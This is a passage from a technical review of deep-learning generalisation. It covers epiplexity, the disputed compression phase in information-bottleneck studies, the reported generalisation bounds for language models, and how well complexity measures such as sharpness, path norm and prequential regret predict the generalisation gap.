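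The trade-off disappears if the model can measure similarity with unlimited precision, because both scores can approach 100%. It also applies to telling several items apart at once, which many tasks don't require. Some evidence links compression to better generalisation. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* describes a late phase of pretraining in which representations become more compressed while performance on other tasks improves. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay can also make a language model easier to train further. Whether compression harms later learning depends on what it removes.

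### Epiplexity: how much structure a learner can extract

If future tasks are unknown, one might want training data that teach a model as much reusable structure as possible, even at the price of a higher loss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure that structure. They start from a two-part code but allow only programs that can compute the probability of the data, and generate samples, within a time limit T. For data X, let P* be the program that minimises

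length of P + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Here E is the average over X. For P*, the first term is the data's *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a string that repeats 01 has little of either. The time limit matters for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, one could describe the string by its generator and seed, but within a realistic time limit nearly all of it counts as random.

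Cellular automata show that data generated by a short program can be hard to learn. These automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps under three equally short rules. Under rule 15, the loss quickly reached its minimum, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30, the loss didn't fall and the data looked entirely random. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure.

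Nobody can search all programs, so in practice the candidates are neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the regret of the prequential code, meaning the extra bits it uses compared with the final network. This is approximately the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the losses on six successive items are 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2, 3 and 3 bits, and the final network would need 3 bits for each. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7 bits. The estimate is small if the loss never falls or falls at once. To estimate the epiplexity of a data set, researchers try different network sizes and amounts of training within a fixed computing budget and keep the combination with the shortest total code.

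The estimate can go wrong if the network memorises, because it would count the large regret from memorising random labels as structure. The method therefore works best when each training item is new to the network, though even then the estimate isn't a strict upper bound. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, *requential coding*, in which a student network learns from samples produced by a teacher network. Its code length is approximately the sum of the KL divergences from teacher to student over all training steps. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the rough method. The rough estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two rank data sets similarly.

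Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data. In one experiment, transformers learned from records of chess games that gave either the moves followed by the final board position, or the position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough computing power, the position-first format led to higher loss but also higher epiplexity. With little computing power, the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns that the two formats share.

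The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models were equally accurate on chess puzzles, where they had to find the best move. The model with the higher loss was significantly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much, probably because recovering the moves had forced it to learn more about positions.

In a similar comparison between kinds of data, Finzi and colleagues found that web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. The images contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was random detail such as exact pixel values. The ranking fits the observation that training on text tends to transfer more widely than training on images, although three data sets are too few to establish a general relationship.

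Epiplexity keeps the preference for short descriptions, because it is still calculated from the model that gives a data set the shortest total code. But when someone chooses between data sets, the more useful one may be the one whose best model is longer. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, since a model can learn a great deal of structure that the task doesn't need. Epiplexity is also hard to use as a training objective. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of estimating it gives a signal for each batch of examples that is easy to compute and that gradient descent could follow.

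## Do networks compress what they represent as they train?

A learner that follows the information bottleneck keeps only the information that predicts its target. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that deep networks come to do this through ordinary training, with no complexity term in the objective. On their account, a network first fits the labels and then spends most of its training discarding information about its inputs. They believed this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. If so, the bottleneck would explain how the unpenalised networks in Zhang's experiments generalised. Researchers have since argued over whether the compression is real and whether it helps.

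### Two phases in a small network

The networks in the 2017 experiments had twelve on-off inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns, or 12 bits. The target was a yes-or-no label. The patterns fell into 64 groups, and all patterns within a group had the same chance of a "yes", so identifying the group, which takes at most 6 bits, was enough to predict the label as well as possible. A network could therefore discard half the information about its input without making its predictions worse. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and nearly all the neurons used tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

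Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point on the *information plane*. The horizontal position is I(X;T), the layer's information about the input, and the vertical position is I(T;Y), its information about the label. To estimate both, they sorted each neuron's output into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, then counted how often each pattern of bins occurred across the 4,096 inputs. They repeated this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

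In a short first phase, the points moved up as the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they moved left as the layers lost information about the input, and ended close to the best trade-off the bottleneck theory allows.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to noise in training. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples, so its direction is partly random. Early on, the average gradient was much larger than its random fluctuations. Once the training error was small, the fluctuations dominated and the weights moved almost at random among settings that fit the data. They argued that this movement erases details of the input that the task doesn't need.

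In *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, Alomrani (2021) objects that they gave no derivation for this step. Alomrani also notes that when the training sample was small, the networks overfitted in the first phase and then lost useful information in the second, so compression wasn't always beneficial even in the original experiments.

### How the bins can create compression

These networks were deterministic, so with 4,096 equally likely inputs the true I(X;T) stays at 12 bits throughout training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the 2017 measurement with smaller and smaller bins. The estimates approached a constant 12 bits, which showed that the apparent fall in I(X;T) had come from the width of the bins.

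A single neuron is enough to show how this happens. Suppose its input x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability and its output is tanh(wx), where the weight w grows during training. The table gives the estimated information in bits for this neuron and for a ReLU neuron, which outputs wx when wx is positive and zero otherwise.

| Weight w | tanh, 30 bins | tanh, 2,000 bins | ReLU, bins as wide as the 30 |
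|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The four tanh outputs differ at every weight, so the true value is always 2 bits, but the estimate with 30 bins rises and then falls. At w = 3 the two positive inputs give outputs of 0.995 and almost exactly 1, which land in the same bin. The ReLU neuron gives zero for both negative inputs, so its true value is 1.5 bits. Its outputs move further apart as the weight grows, so the estimate never falls.

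*What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) reports that Saxe and colleagues had found the same dependence on the activation function in whole networks in 2018. Networks with ReLU units showed no compression under the binned estimate, although their gradients went through the same change from mostly signal to mostly noise. The ReLU networks still generalised well, and a deep linear network also generalised without compressing.

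Some later studies did find compression without tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reports compression with several activation functions, measured using estimators that adapt to the network's activity. The amount of compression varied widely between networks that differed only in their initial weights. Weight decay increased compression and prevented overfitting, but compression correlated with generalisation only in the last layer.

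Alomrani points to invertible networks as a more direct counterexample. The input can be reconstructed exactly from their invertible layers, so those layers can't lose information about it, yet these networks have matched the best networks of their time on standard benchmarks.

Goldfeld and colleagues also asked what the binned estimate had been measuring. They added random noise to every neuron's output, during and after training, which makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights. With small amounts of noise, the networks behaved much like ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, they averaged 50 errors without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

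In a noisy network, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters of activity that remain distinguishable despite the noise. Training tends to pull inputs of the same class together, and when their activity becomes indistinguishable, I(X;T) falls. It didn't fall in every network, but its changes always followed the clustering. Ordinary deterministic networks formed clusters too, and the binned estimate tracked them. The early experiments had therefore observed a real change in the geometry of the activity, not a loss of information.

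### Networks whose information can be counted

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons can produce at most 1,024 patterns. Since the input determines the pattern, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the patterns, which one can estimate by counting how often each pattern occurs.

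Counting works only for narrow layers. With 1,000 samples, the estimate becomes too low at around seven or eight neurons and eventually levels off near 10 bits, because every sample then produces a different pattern. For data sets with 10,000 test images, Nothnagel and Geiger therefore measured only layers of ten neurons. They calculate that a reliable estimate for even eight neurons with 8-bit outputs, a precision used in an earlier study, would require about 10³⁵ samples.

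Most of their networks compressed. In a large majority of the experiments with weight decay, the information at the end of training was at least 25% below its peak. One network trained on handwritten digits ended just above the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. In the examples they plotted, the information was highest at the start of training, without the initial rise seen in tanh networks.

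They then compared the final I(X;T) with accuracy on held-out data. Of 19 rank correlations, covering different data sets, architectures and layers, four were significantly negative, meaning that more compressed networks were more accurate. Twelve were significantly positive, meaning the opposite, although two of those came from layers too wide to estimate I(X;T) reliably. On handwritten digits alone, the correlation was −0.76 for one architecture and 0.78 for another.

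A representation can contain little information about the input because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it has dropped things the task needs. The second case makes some of the positive correlations between information and accuracy almost unavoidable. The two strongest, 0.86 and 0.78, came from architectures in which one layer had only 2 to 10 neurons. Two on-off neurons can pass on only four patterns, which is too few to distinguish ten classes. But the correlation was also 0.77 in a small network trained on pictures of clothing, which had no such narrow layer. Only the weight decay and the initial weights varied in that network. Moderate weight decay raised both the information and the accuracy, and stronger weight decay lowered both.

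### Tight clusters can hold a lot of information

Goldfeld's results might suggest that clustering can stand in for compression. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested this on about 500 fully trained networks, covering eight architectures and five image and text data sets. One group of networks used a variant of the variational bottleneck, in which the network learns how much noise to add. The other group multiplied its activity by noise of a fixed strength and was trained with an extra term in its objective that encouraged or discouraged clustering.

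The clustering measure divides the spread within each class by the squared distance between class centres, so a low value means tight clusters. In both groups, networks with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input. The rank correlation between the clustering measure and this information was −0.75 on the training data in the first group and −0.46 in the second.

The information a network keeps about its input depends on the size of its clusters relative to the noise. Suppose the activity for one class forms a cluster that follows a bell curve with variance s, and the network adds noise with variance v. Each dimension then holds ½ log₂(1 + s/v) bits about which member of the class the input was. A loose cluster with s = 1 and v = 1 holds 0.5 bits per dimension, while a much tighter one with s = 0.01 and v = 0.0001 holds 3.3. In Goldfeld's networks the noise was fixed,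 so tighter clusters meant less information. A network that can reduce its own noise may keep more information even as its clusters tighten.

The correlation wasn't stable either. It was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three sets of networks from the second group that differed in how far they underfitted or overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a network generalises may affect both its clustering and its information, instead of resulting from them. In the first group, networks with more information were also more accurate on test data (a correlation of 0.74), because the strongest compression caused underfitting.

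### Redefining compression

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, restored the compression phase by changing the quantity plotted on the horizontal axis. Their theory is based on *synergy*, the information that several input features give together but not separately. If the input is two coin tosses and the output is whether they differ, neither toss alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it.

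Their complexity term measures how much information a single input feature, or all the features except one, gives about the output, averaged over the features. Correct outputs get more weight. The term is zero for a network that correctly outputs whether two coin tosses differ, and half a bit for one that correctly copies the first toss. Each network's output contains one bit about the input, so the ordinary measure is the same for both.

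Westphal and colleagues trained networks with five activation functions. The ordinary binned estimate showed compression only with tanh, while the new term fell during training with all five. It also fell in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. They reduced each image's 3,072 pixel values to 50 components before calculating the term. Most of their estimates still used bins, though they repeated the results with another method.

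This doesn't confirm the 2017 claim, because the new term compares input features with the network's final output and can fall while every hidden layer keeps all its information about the input. Westphal and colleagues report that a related measure of synergy correlated with a smaller generalisation gap across image classifiers of eight depths (r = −0.79), but depth could have affected both the measure and the gap.

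### Language models

All these networks are small by current standards. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues applied the same ideas to large language models. They mainly studied the OLMo2 models, whose developers release copies saved at many points during pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word).

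Binning every neuron would need far too much memory at this scale. They therefore used a *soft-entropy* estimate, which Conklin had introduced in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) and which works as follows:

1. Run the model on 10,000 passages of web text and record the activity of every layer at every token.
2. Scale each list of activity values to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
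3. Compare it with 100 randomly chosen directions and divide a total share of 1 among them, with most going to the closest.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each kind of token separately, and take the average entropy, weighted by how common each token is.

The difference between the entropies in steps 4 and 5 is the estimate of I(X;T), where X is the current token. The difference is large if the activity for each token points in its own direction. Replacing the current token with the next one gives the information about the target. Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with sequences of two, three and four tokens instead of single tokens.

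In the model with 7 billion weights, information about the current token and information about the next one both rose early in pretraining. Then the first fell while the second stayed about the same. The change came as the model's loss began to level off, much as in the 2017 account. With sequences of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell in the later phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can't easily compress one without the other.

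The model with 32 billion weights followed a similar path. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase, but then its measurements oscillated and moved slowly away from the theoretical limit. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights and 11 trillion tokens of training text, also did not approach the limit. But in the Pythia family, trained on only about 300 billion tokens, a model with 1.4 billion weights went through the two phases, and one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in pretraining. The amount of data relative to the model's size may therefore matter more than size alone. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports a different pattern, in which pretraining alternates between steps that lower the loss but raise the entropy of the representations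 and steps that lower both.

Conklin and colleagues next compared measurements of 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They took the measurements on general web text, not on the benchmark questions.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
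| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Second measurement divided by the first | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

They call the ratio in the third row *optimality* and treat it as a measure of closeness to the bottleneck limit. It correlated with scores in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge but not with instruction following (0.07). Information about preferences best predicted overall scores, perhaps partly because people often prefer the more relevant or correct answer, so this measurement overlaps with what the benchmarks test.

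### What the language-model estimate measures

The soft-entropy estimate has the same basic limitation as bins. The exact activity of a layer would probably identify the current token at every stage of training, so the true I(X;T) would hardly change. The estimate can still fall because it blurs directions that are close together. For the 32-billion-weight model, if one reference direction's cosine similarity to the activity is 0.01 higher than another's, it gets about nine times the share. The estimate tracks how distinctly the directions separate tokens at that resolution and ignores any information in the size of the activity.

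Conklin and colleagues at least apply the blur consistently, adjusting it for the number of dimensions so that they can compare models of different widths. The two-phase path of the 7-billion-weight model also remained when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they measured it on two other collections of text. These checks make it likely that the geometry really changes in this way, but they can't show that the change is a loss of information.

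The limit is also a simplification. Nobody can compute the best possible encoder for natural language, so Conklin and colleagues use a straight line on which every bit about the input gives a bit about the target. They acknowledge that the true limit can be lower. In the example of the four skies, the smallest code that keeps all the information about rain uses 2 bits and gives 0.325 bits about rain, a ratio of 0.16. Merging the skies in pairs raises the ratio to 0.28 but loses some of that information. A higher ratio can therefore mean that a model keeps less information about the target, without being any closer to the true limit.

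The line also may not apply to single tokens. The rule that a representation can't contain more information about the target than about the input holds only if the input is everything the representation depends on, and a language model's activity also depends on earlier text. After "the United States of", a layer could represent "America" strongly and retain almost nothing about "of", which would put it above the line. Some estimates for four-token sequences do appear to cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and to how close all the models are to it.

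Model size could explain part of the link with benchmark scores, because larger models usually score higher and, in OLMo2, compress more. If size correlated at 0.7 with both optimality and scores, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between the two. The coefficients in the table don't adjust for size. Conklin and colleagues also plot correlations adjusted for the number of weights, but their discussion relies on the unadjusted ones. The models also differed in training data, amount of training and later tuning. Models from the same family share many of these features, so the 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent cases.

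### From correlation to cause

In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay written to accompany the study, Conklin writes that compression is "the reason why a model like an LLM can generalize so well." Conklin argues that a model without room for every detail has to represent things that play similar roles in similar ways, so it can handle a new prompt based on the prompt's resemblance to familiar ones.

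The timing in OLMo2 only partly fits this. Compression began as the loss was levelling off, so most of the improvement in predicting the next token came earlier, while the representations were still expanding. Compression could still have improved other abilities later, but longer training could also have caused both the compression and those improvements, without one causing the other.

Conklin and colleagues propose using the estimate to choose between saved copies of a model or to decide when to stop training, though they haven't yet tested either. The estimate needs only one pass over ordinary text, which takes much less compute than running a set of benchmarks. A correlation would be enough for either use, whatever its cause, if it also held among copies of the same model, not only between different models.

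A correlation between compression and generalisation isn't enough to show that compressing more will make a model generalise better. In the binary networks, the sign of the correlation depended on whether the networks had lost irrelevant details or information they needed, and I(X;T) alone can't distinguish the two. Testing whether compression improves generalisation requires changing the amount of compression while keeping the model, data and length of training the same. Experiments that add a compression term to the objective try to do this.

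## Which complexity measures bound or predict the generalisation gap?

Many researchers have looked for a single number, computed from a trained network or its training run, that accounts for the generalisation gap. Such a number can succeed in two ways. A theorem may use it to put an upper limit on the test loss, which is informative if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing and *vacuous* otherwise. The number may also rank networks correctly, with higher scores for larger gaps, whether or not a theorem links the two.

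A complexity measure can give a useful guarantee without predicting which networks generalise better, and the reverse is also possible. A guarantee of at most 30% error for every network would be far better than guessing among ten classes, but it could not rank the networks because it would be the same for all of them. A measure that always equalled a million times the gap would rank networks perfectly, but it would usually be too large to give a useful guarantee.

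### Guarantees for networks and language models

The description-length guarantee can be calculated from the file size of a compressed trained network, but with 50,000 examples it becomes vacuous once the file reaches about 18 kilobytes. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy avoided this limit by using PAC-Bayes and searching directly for a distribution over weights that gave a good bound. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, describe this as the step that made PAC-Bayes usable for deep networks. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds through compression, by restricting training to a few directions in weight space and then rounding the result to a few bits per number.

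Language models raise a further problem because the theorem needs independent examples and neighbouring tokens are not independent, as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains. Whole documents can serve as the examples instead, but modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) still obtained a non-vacuous bound this way by compressing a model by a factor of more than 100, but the compression ruined the model's performance.

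In a second paper that year, they treated individual tokens as the examples. They kept every context in the training text fixed and asked what the loss would be if only the next token were drawn again. This gives vastly more examples, but the guarantee covers new continuations of the training contexts, not new documents.

Finzi and colleagues sharpened the token-level bound and applied it to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. They chose checkpoints at which each model had trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. The method has three steps:

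1. Round each weight to 4 bits.
2. Mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. No token then has a probability near zero, so the loss has a maximum.
3. Divide the length of the rounded model, in nats, by the number of training tokens. Apart from a tiny correction, this is the complexity per token, C.

The guarantee is then

test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + rounding loss,

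where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how far the loss on each token strays from what the model itself expects. The training loss is that of the original model, but the test loss is that of the rounded and smoothed one.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight. C is then 3 ln 2 / 20, which they round to 1/9.

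| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.2 |
| √(2C), the cost of smoothing | 0.5 |
| Σ√C, for variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Loss from rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guarantee is a test loss of at most 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The guarantee is therefore much better than uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens, which would score about 11 nats. But a language model that trains on each token only once has a true generalisation gap close to zero, so nearly all of the 1.8 nats between the training loss and the bound is slack.

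In the Pythia models, the guaranteed loss fell as the models grew, but most of the guaranteed gap did not. With fixed numbers of bits and tokens per weight, C is the same at every size, and so are the gap's two largest terms. To argue that C should fall too, Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in each model from the regret of its prequential code. This estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. For models of Pythia's size, though, it exceeded the size of the rounded model, and regret does not provide a code from which the model could be decoded.

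*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplied such a code, and the work on epiplexity also used a version of it. A student network trains on its own samples. At each step, it generates a long list of candidate batches from random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender identifies one batch for the student to train on, chosen so that the accepted batches follow the distribution of a stronger teacher network. Identifying the batch takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is very few if the two networks nearly agree. The receiver can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data.

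For compute-optimal language models, this code uses about 1 bit per weight. In the example above, going from 3 bits to 1 would lower the sum of the two largest terms from about 1.7 nats to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues report that, for models with a billion weights, the code gives better bounds than 4-bit rounding would, even if the rounding did not hurt performance. The code's length also grew more slowly than the number of weights, so C fell with scale, and larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the complexity terms rose faster than the training loss fell, and the guarantee was best after about one pass.

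Sending a model this way would be impractically slow, because the number of candidate batches grows exponentially with the KL divergence. But the theorem requires only the length of the code, and calculating that length takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

The code can be even shorter if the receiver already has the pretrained model, because only the change to its weights has to be compressed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning.

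### What a bound on a compressed model explains

These guarantees apply to a stand-in for the original network, either a rounded copy or a student. If the stand-in predicts nearly as well as the original, a good predictor with a short description exists. This does not show that the original generalises because it is simple, since the bits that rounding removes could include memorised training examples.

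The compressed classifier can also behave quite differently from the original. Suppose it gets 20% of its training examples and 22% of new ones wrong, while the original gets 0% and 8% wrong. A guarantee of at most 25% error on new examples would be tight for the compressed classifier, but mainly because it underfits. Zhang and Louis found something like this when they examined the 2022 bounds. The compressed networks had a large training error, which rose towards their test error as the training set grew. The KL term, which is supposed to measure complexity, hardly changed with the number of examples. They conclude that the bound may reflect the compression method more than the reasons the original network generalises.

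Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid a stand-in by bounding the gap of the trained network itself. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, their bound for fully connected networks is

gap ≲ √( Σ (inputs + outputs) × effective rank / n ),

where the sum runs over the layers. The *effective rank* is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's inputs vary appreciably. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but if its inputs vary in only 10 directions it adds just 20,000 to the sum. In Li and Xu's experiments, larger networks often had a smaller total. Calculating the bound from the training examples alone requires a further assumption, however: that the training examples show the same important directions as new examples would. Nobody has yet proved this from general properties of trained networks.

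### Ranking trained networks

In 2019 Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure with a form of Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Two of the measures combined the size of the weights with *sharpness*, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scored 0.36 and 0.40. A score of 0.40 means ordering 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference.

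*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports that measures that multiply the layers' norms together, which several theoretical bounds use, also correlated only weakly with the generalisation gap. Another large comparison, by Dziugaite and colleagues in 2020, found no measure that explained generalisation under every change to the training.

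Zhang and Louis show that the *path norm* can differ greatly between networks with similar test error. It is calculated by multiplying the squared weights along every route from input to output, adding up the products and taking the square root. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on pictures of clothing, using training sets of different sizes and three optimiser settings that gave much the same test error. With ordinary gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and moved both up and down. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of 10,000.

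The size of a network's weights can be a poor predictor of generalisation, partly because different weights can compute the same function. If a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to about 100. The path norm stays the same under this rescaling, but not under every change an optimiser makes. Cheng and colleagues point out that a quantity can work well as a penalty and still be a poor predictor of which networks generalise. For example, weight decay may improve a network during training even though the size of the weights doesn't predict which of two trained networks generalises better.

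One PAC-Bayes measure changed little between optimisers, but Zhang and Louis found that it also barely changed between handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the test errors differed greatly. A bound based on the marginal likelihood, here the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, ranked the three datasets correctly by test error. Zhang and Louis estimate this probability with a theoretical approximation to very wide networks and never use the trained weights, so the bound can't show whether one optimiser generalises better than another.

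Cheng and colleagues got better results by keeping sharpness and complexity separate. They compared only pairs of networks where one was lower on both, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. With well-chosen measures, this was rare across a range of architectures, optimisers and data sets. Perturbing the weights by a substantial amount worked better than measuring curvature at a single point, and the size of a network's outputs was a more reliable measure of complexity than the size of its weights. But the method doesn't apply when one network is sharper and the other more complex, and some settings remained poorly explained.

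*Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a higher Kendall correlation of 0.84, which means 92% of pairs were in the right order. Its measure approximates the number of directions in weight space that noticeably affect the predictions, much like Wilson's effective dimensionality. The networks tested were small image classifiers with at most three layers.

In language models, the rank of internal activity (a count of its independent directions) can be a misleading guide to generalisation. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared this rank across checkpoints during pretraining. In some layers, a higher rank went with better generalisation, the opposite of what one would expect if simpler solutions generalise better. Even within a single layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have either a high or a low rank.

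### Measuring prequential regret

The strongest recent ranking result for a description length comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured the regret of the prequential code. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 15,000 images each. The networks were ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, with three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. Each of these 27 combinations had 20 networks, which differed in their random seed and subset. For each network, the procedure was:

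1. Divide the training images into up to 40 blocks, so that the running total grows by about 14% with each block, from 100 to 15,000.
2. Count 3.3 bits for each label in the first block, which is the cost of guessing among ten classes.
3. Train on all the blocks so far, starting from the previous weights, and add the network's total log-loss on the next block. Repeat until every block has been counted.
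4. Train on all the images and subtract the final network's total log-loss on them. The remainder is the regret.

The table compares regret with information measures that Kawaguchi and colleagues had calculated for networks with the same settings. Both studies left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. The *error gap* is the generalisation gap measured in classification errors.

| Measure | Loss gap: linear | Loss gap: rank | Error gap: linear | Error gap: rank |
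|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck measure with a term for the learned encoder | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information about the input, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Regret had the highest correlation in every column. Its lead was largest in the linear correlations and much smaller when networks were only ranked by their loss gap, where even the average information about the input reached 0.85. Information in the weights may have scored low because it is hard to estimate. Kawaguchi and colleagues had to fit a bell curve to the weights of huge networks, and Yang and colleagues blame the poor result on this step.

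They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, varying the depth, weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). The linear correlations were again 0.9 or higher. Three networks with strong weight decay were outliers, with training accuracy below 25% and negative regret. A negative number can't be a description length, so the theory doesn't apply to these networks. They didn't include the information measures in the comparison because these took too long to compute.

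The theory behind regret applies more narrowly than these correlations might suggest. Yang and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code designed for the weights that this training procedure tends to produce. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one could give them by inferring them from the weights. Nobody can check this assumption directly for a deep network, but it is plausible when the network nearly fits its labels. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that one could infer the labels from its weights.

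From this they derive a guarantee for a fixed set of examples split at random into m for training and n for testing. The guarantee includes the log₂ C(m + n, m) bits needed to specify which examples are in the training set. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, this is about 39,000 bits.

That penalty makes the guarantee vacuous, however small the regret. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split would put all n wrong answers in the test set with probability 1/C(m + n, m). The theorem rules out only outcomes less likely than a fraction of this probability, so it can't rule out a test error of 100%. Regret ranks these networks well, but this theorem doesn't provide a useful guarantee based on it.

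### Why regret follows the gap

There is a simpler explanation for the high correlations, which uses the *excess description length* (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues. For n training examples,

EDL = (total loss on the labels as they are sent) − n × (final test loss).

Regret subtracts the final training loss instead of the final test loss. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, so

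regret / n = EDL / n + generalisation gap.

Suppose Alice needs an average of 1.2 bits to send each label, and the final network has a loss of 0.1 bits on the training examples and 0.7 on new ones. The regret is 1.1 bits per example, made up of an EDL of 0.5 and a loss gap of 0.6. Since regret includes the loss gap, part of the correlation between them is built in.

Donoway and colleagues proved that EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new examples. The average gap is then at most the average regret per example, which is a more useful limit than the theorem gives. For the networks trained in blocks, this limit holds if those trained on fewer images do worse on new ones. Unlike the earlier guarantees, it applies to the average over many training sets, not to one particular network.

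Regret uses losses on images that the network has not yet trained on, although it doesn't require a separate test set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last block contains about 12% of the images, and the network that predicts their labels has trained on the other 88%, so the loss on this block is an ordinary validation loss. The information measures in the table don't have this advantage. Yang and colleagues did not compare regret with the loss on the last block alone, so it is unclear how much the other blocks add.

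Regret may also mean something different in language models, which they have not tested. If a model trains on each token only once, the gap is close to zero and nearly all the regret is EDL. High regret would then show that the model had learned a lot of structure, as it does in the estimates of epiplexity, rather than overfitted.

With random labels, by contrast, new labels are as hard to predict as the ones Alice sent, so EDL is near zero and the generalisation gap accounts for nearly all the regret from memorising. EDL can be negative, because a network that becomes confident in what it has memorised does worse than guessing on new examples, as Cheng and Spiegel's single networks did. Donoway and colleagues interpret a negative value as meaning that training has made generalisation worse.

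### Telling teaching from elicitation

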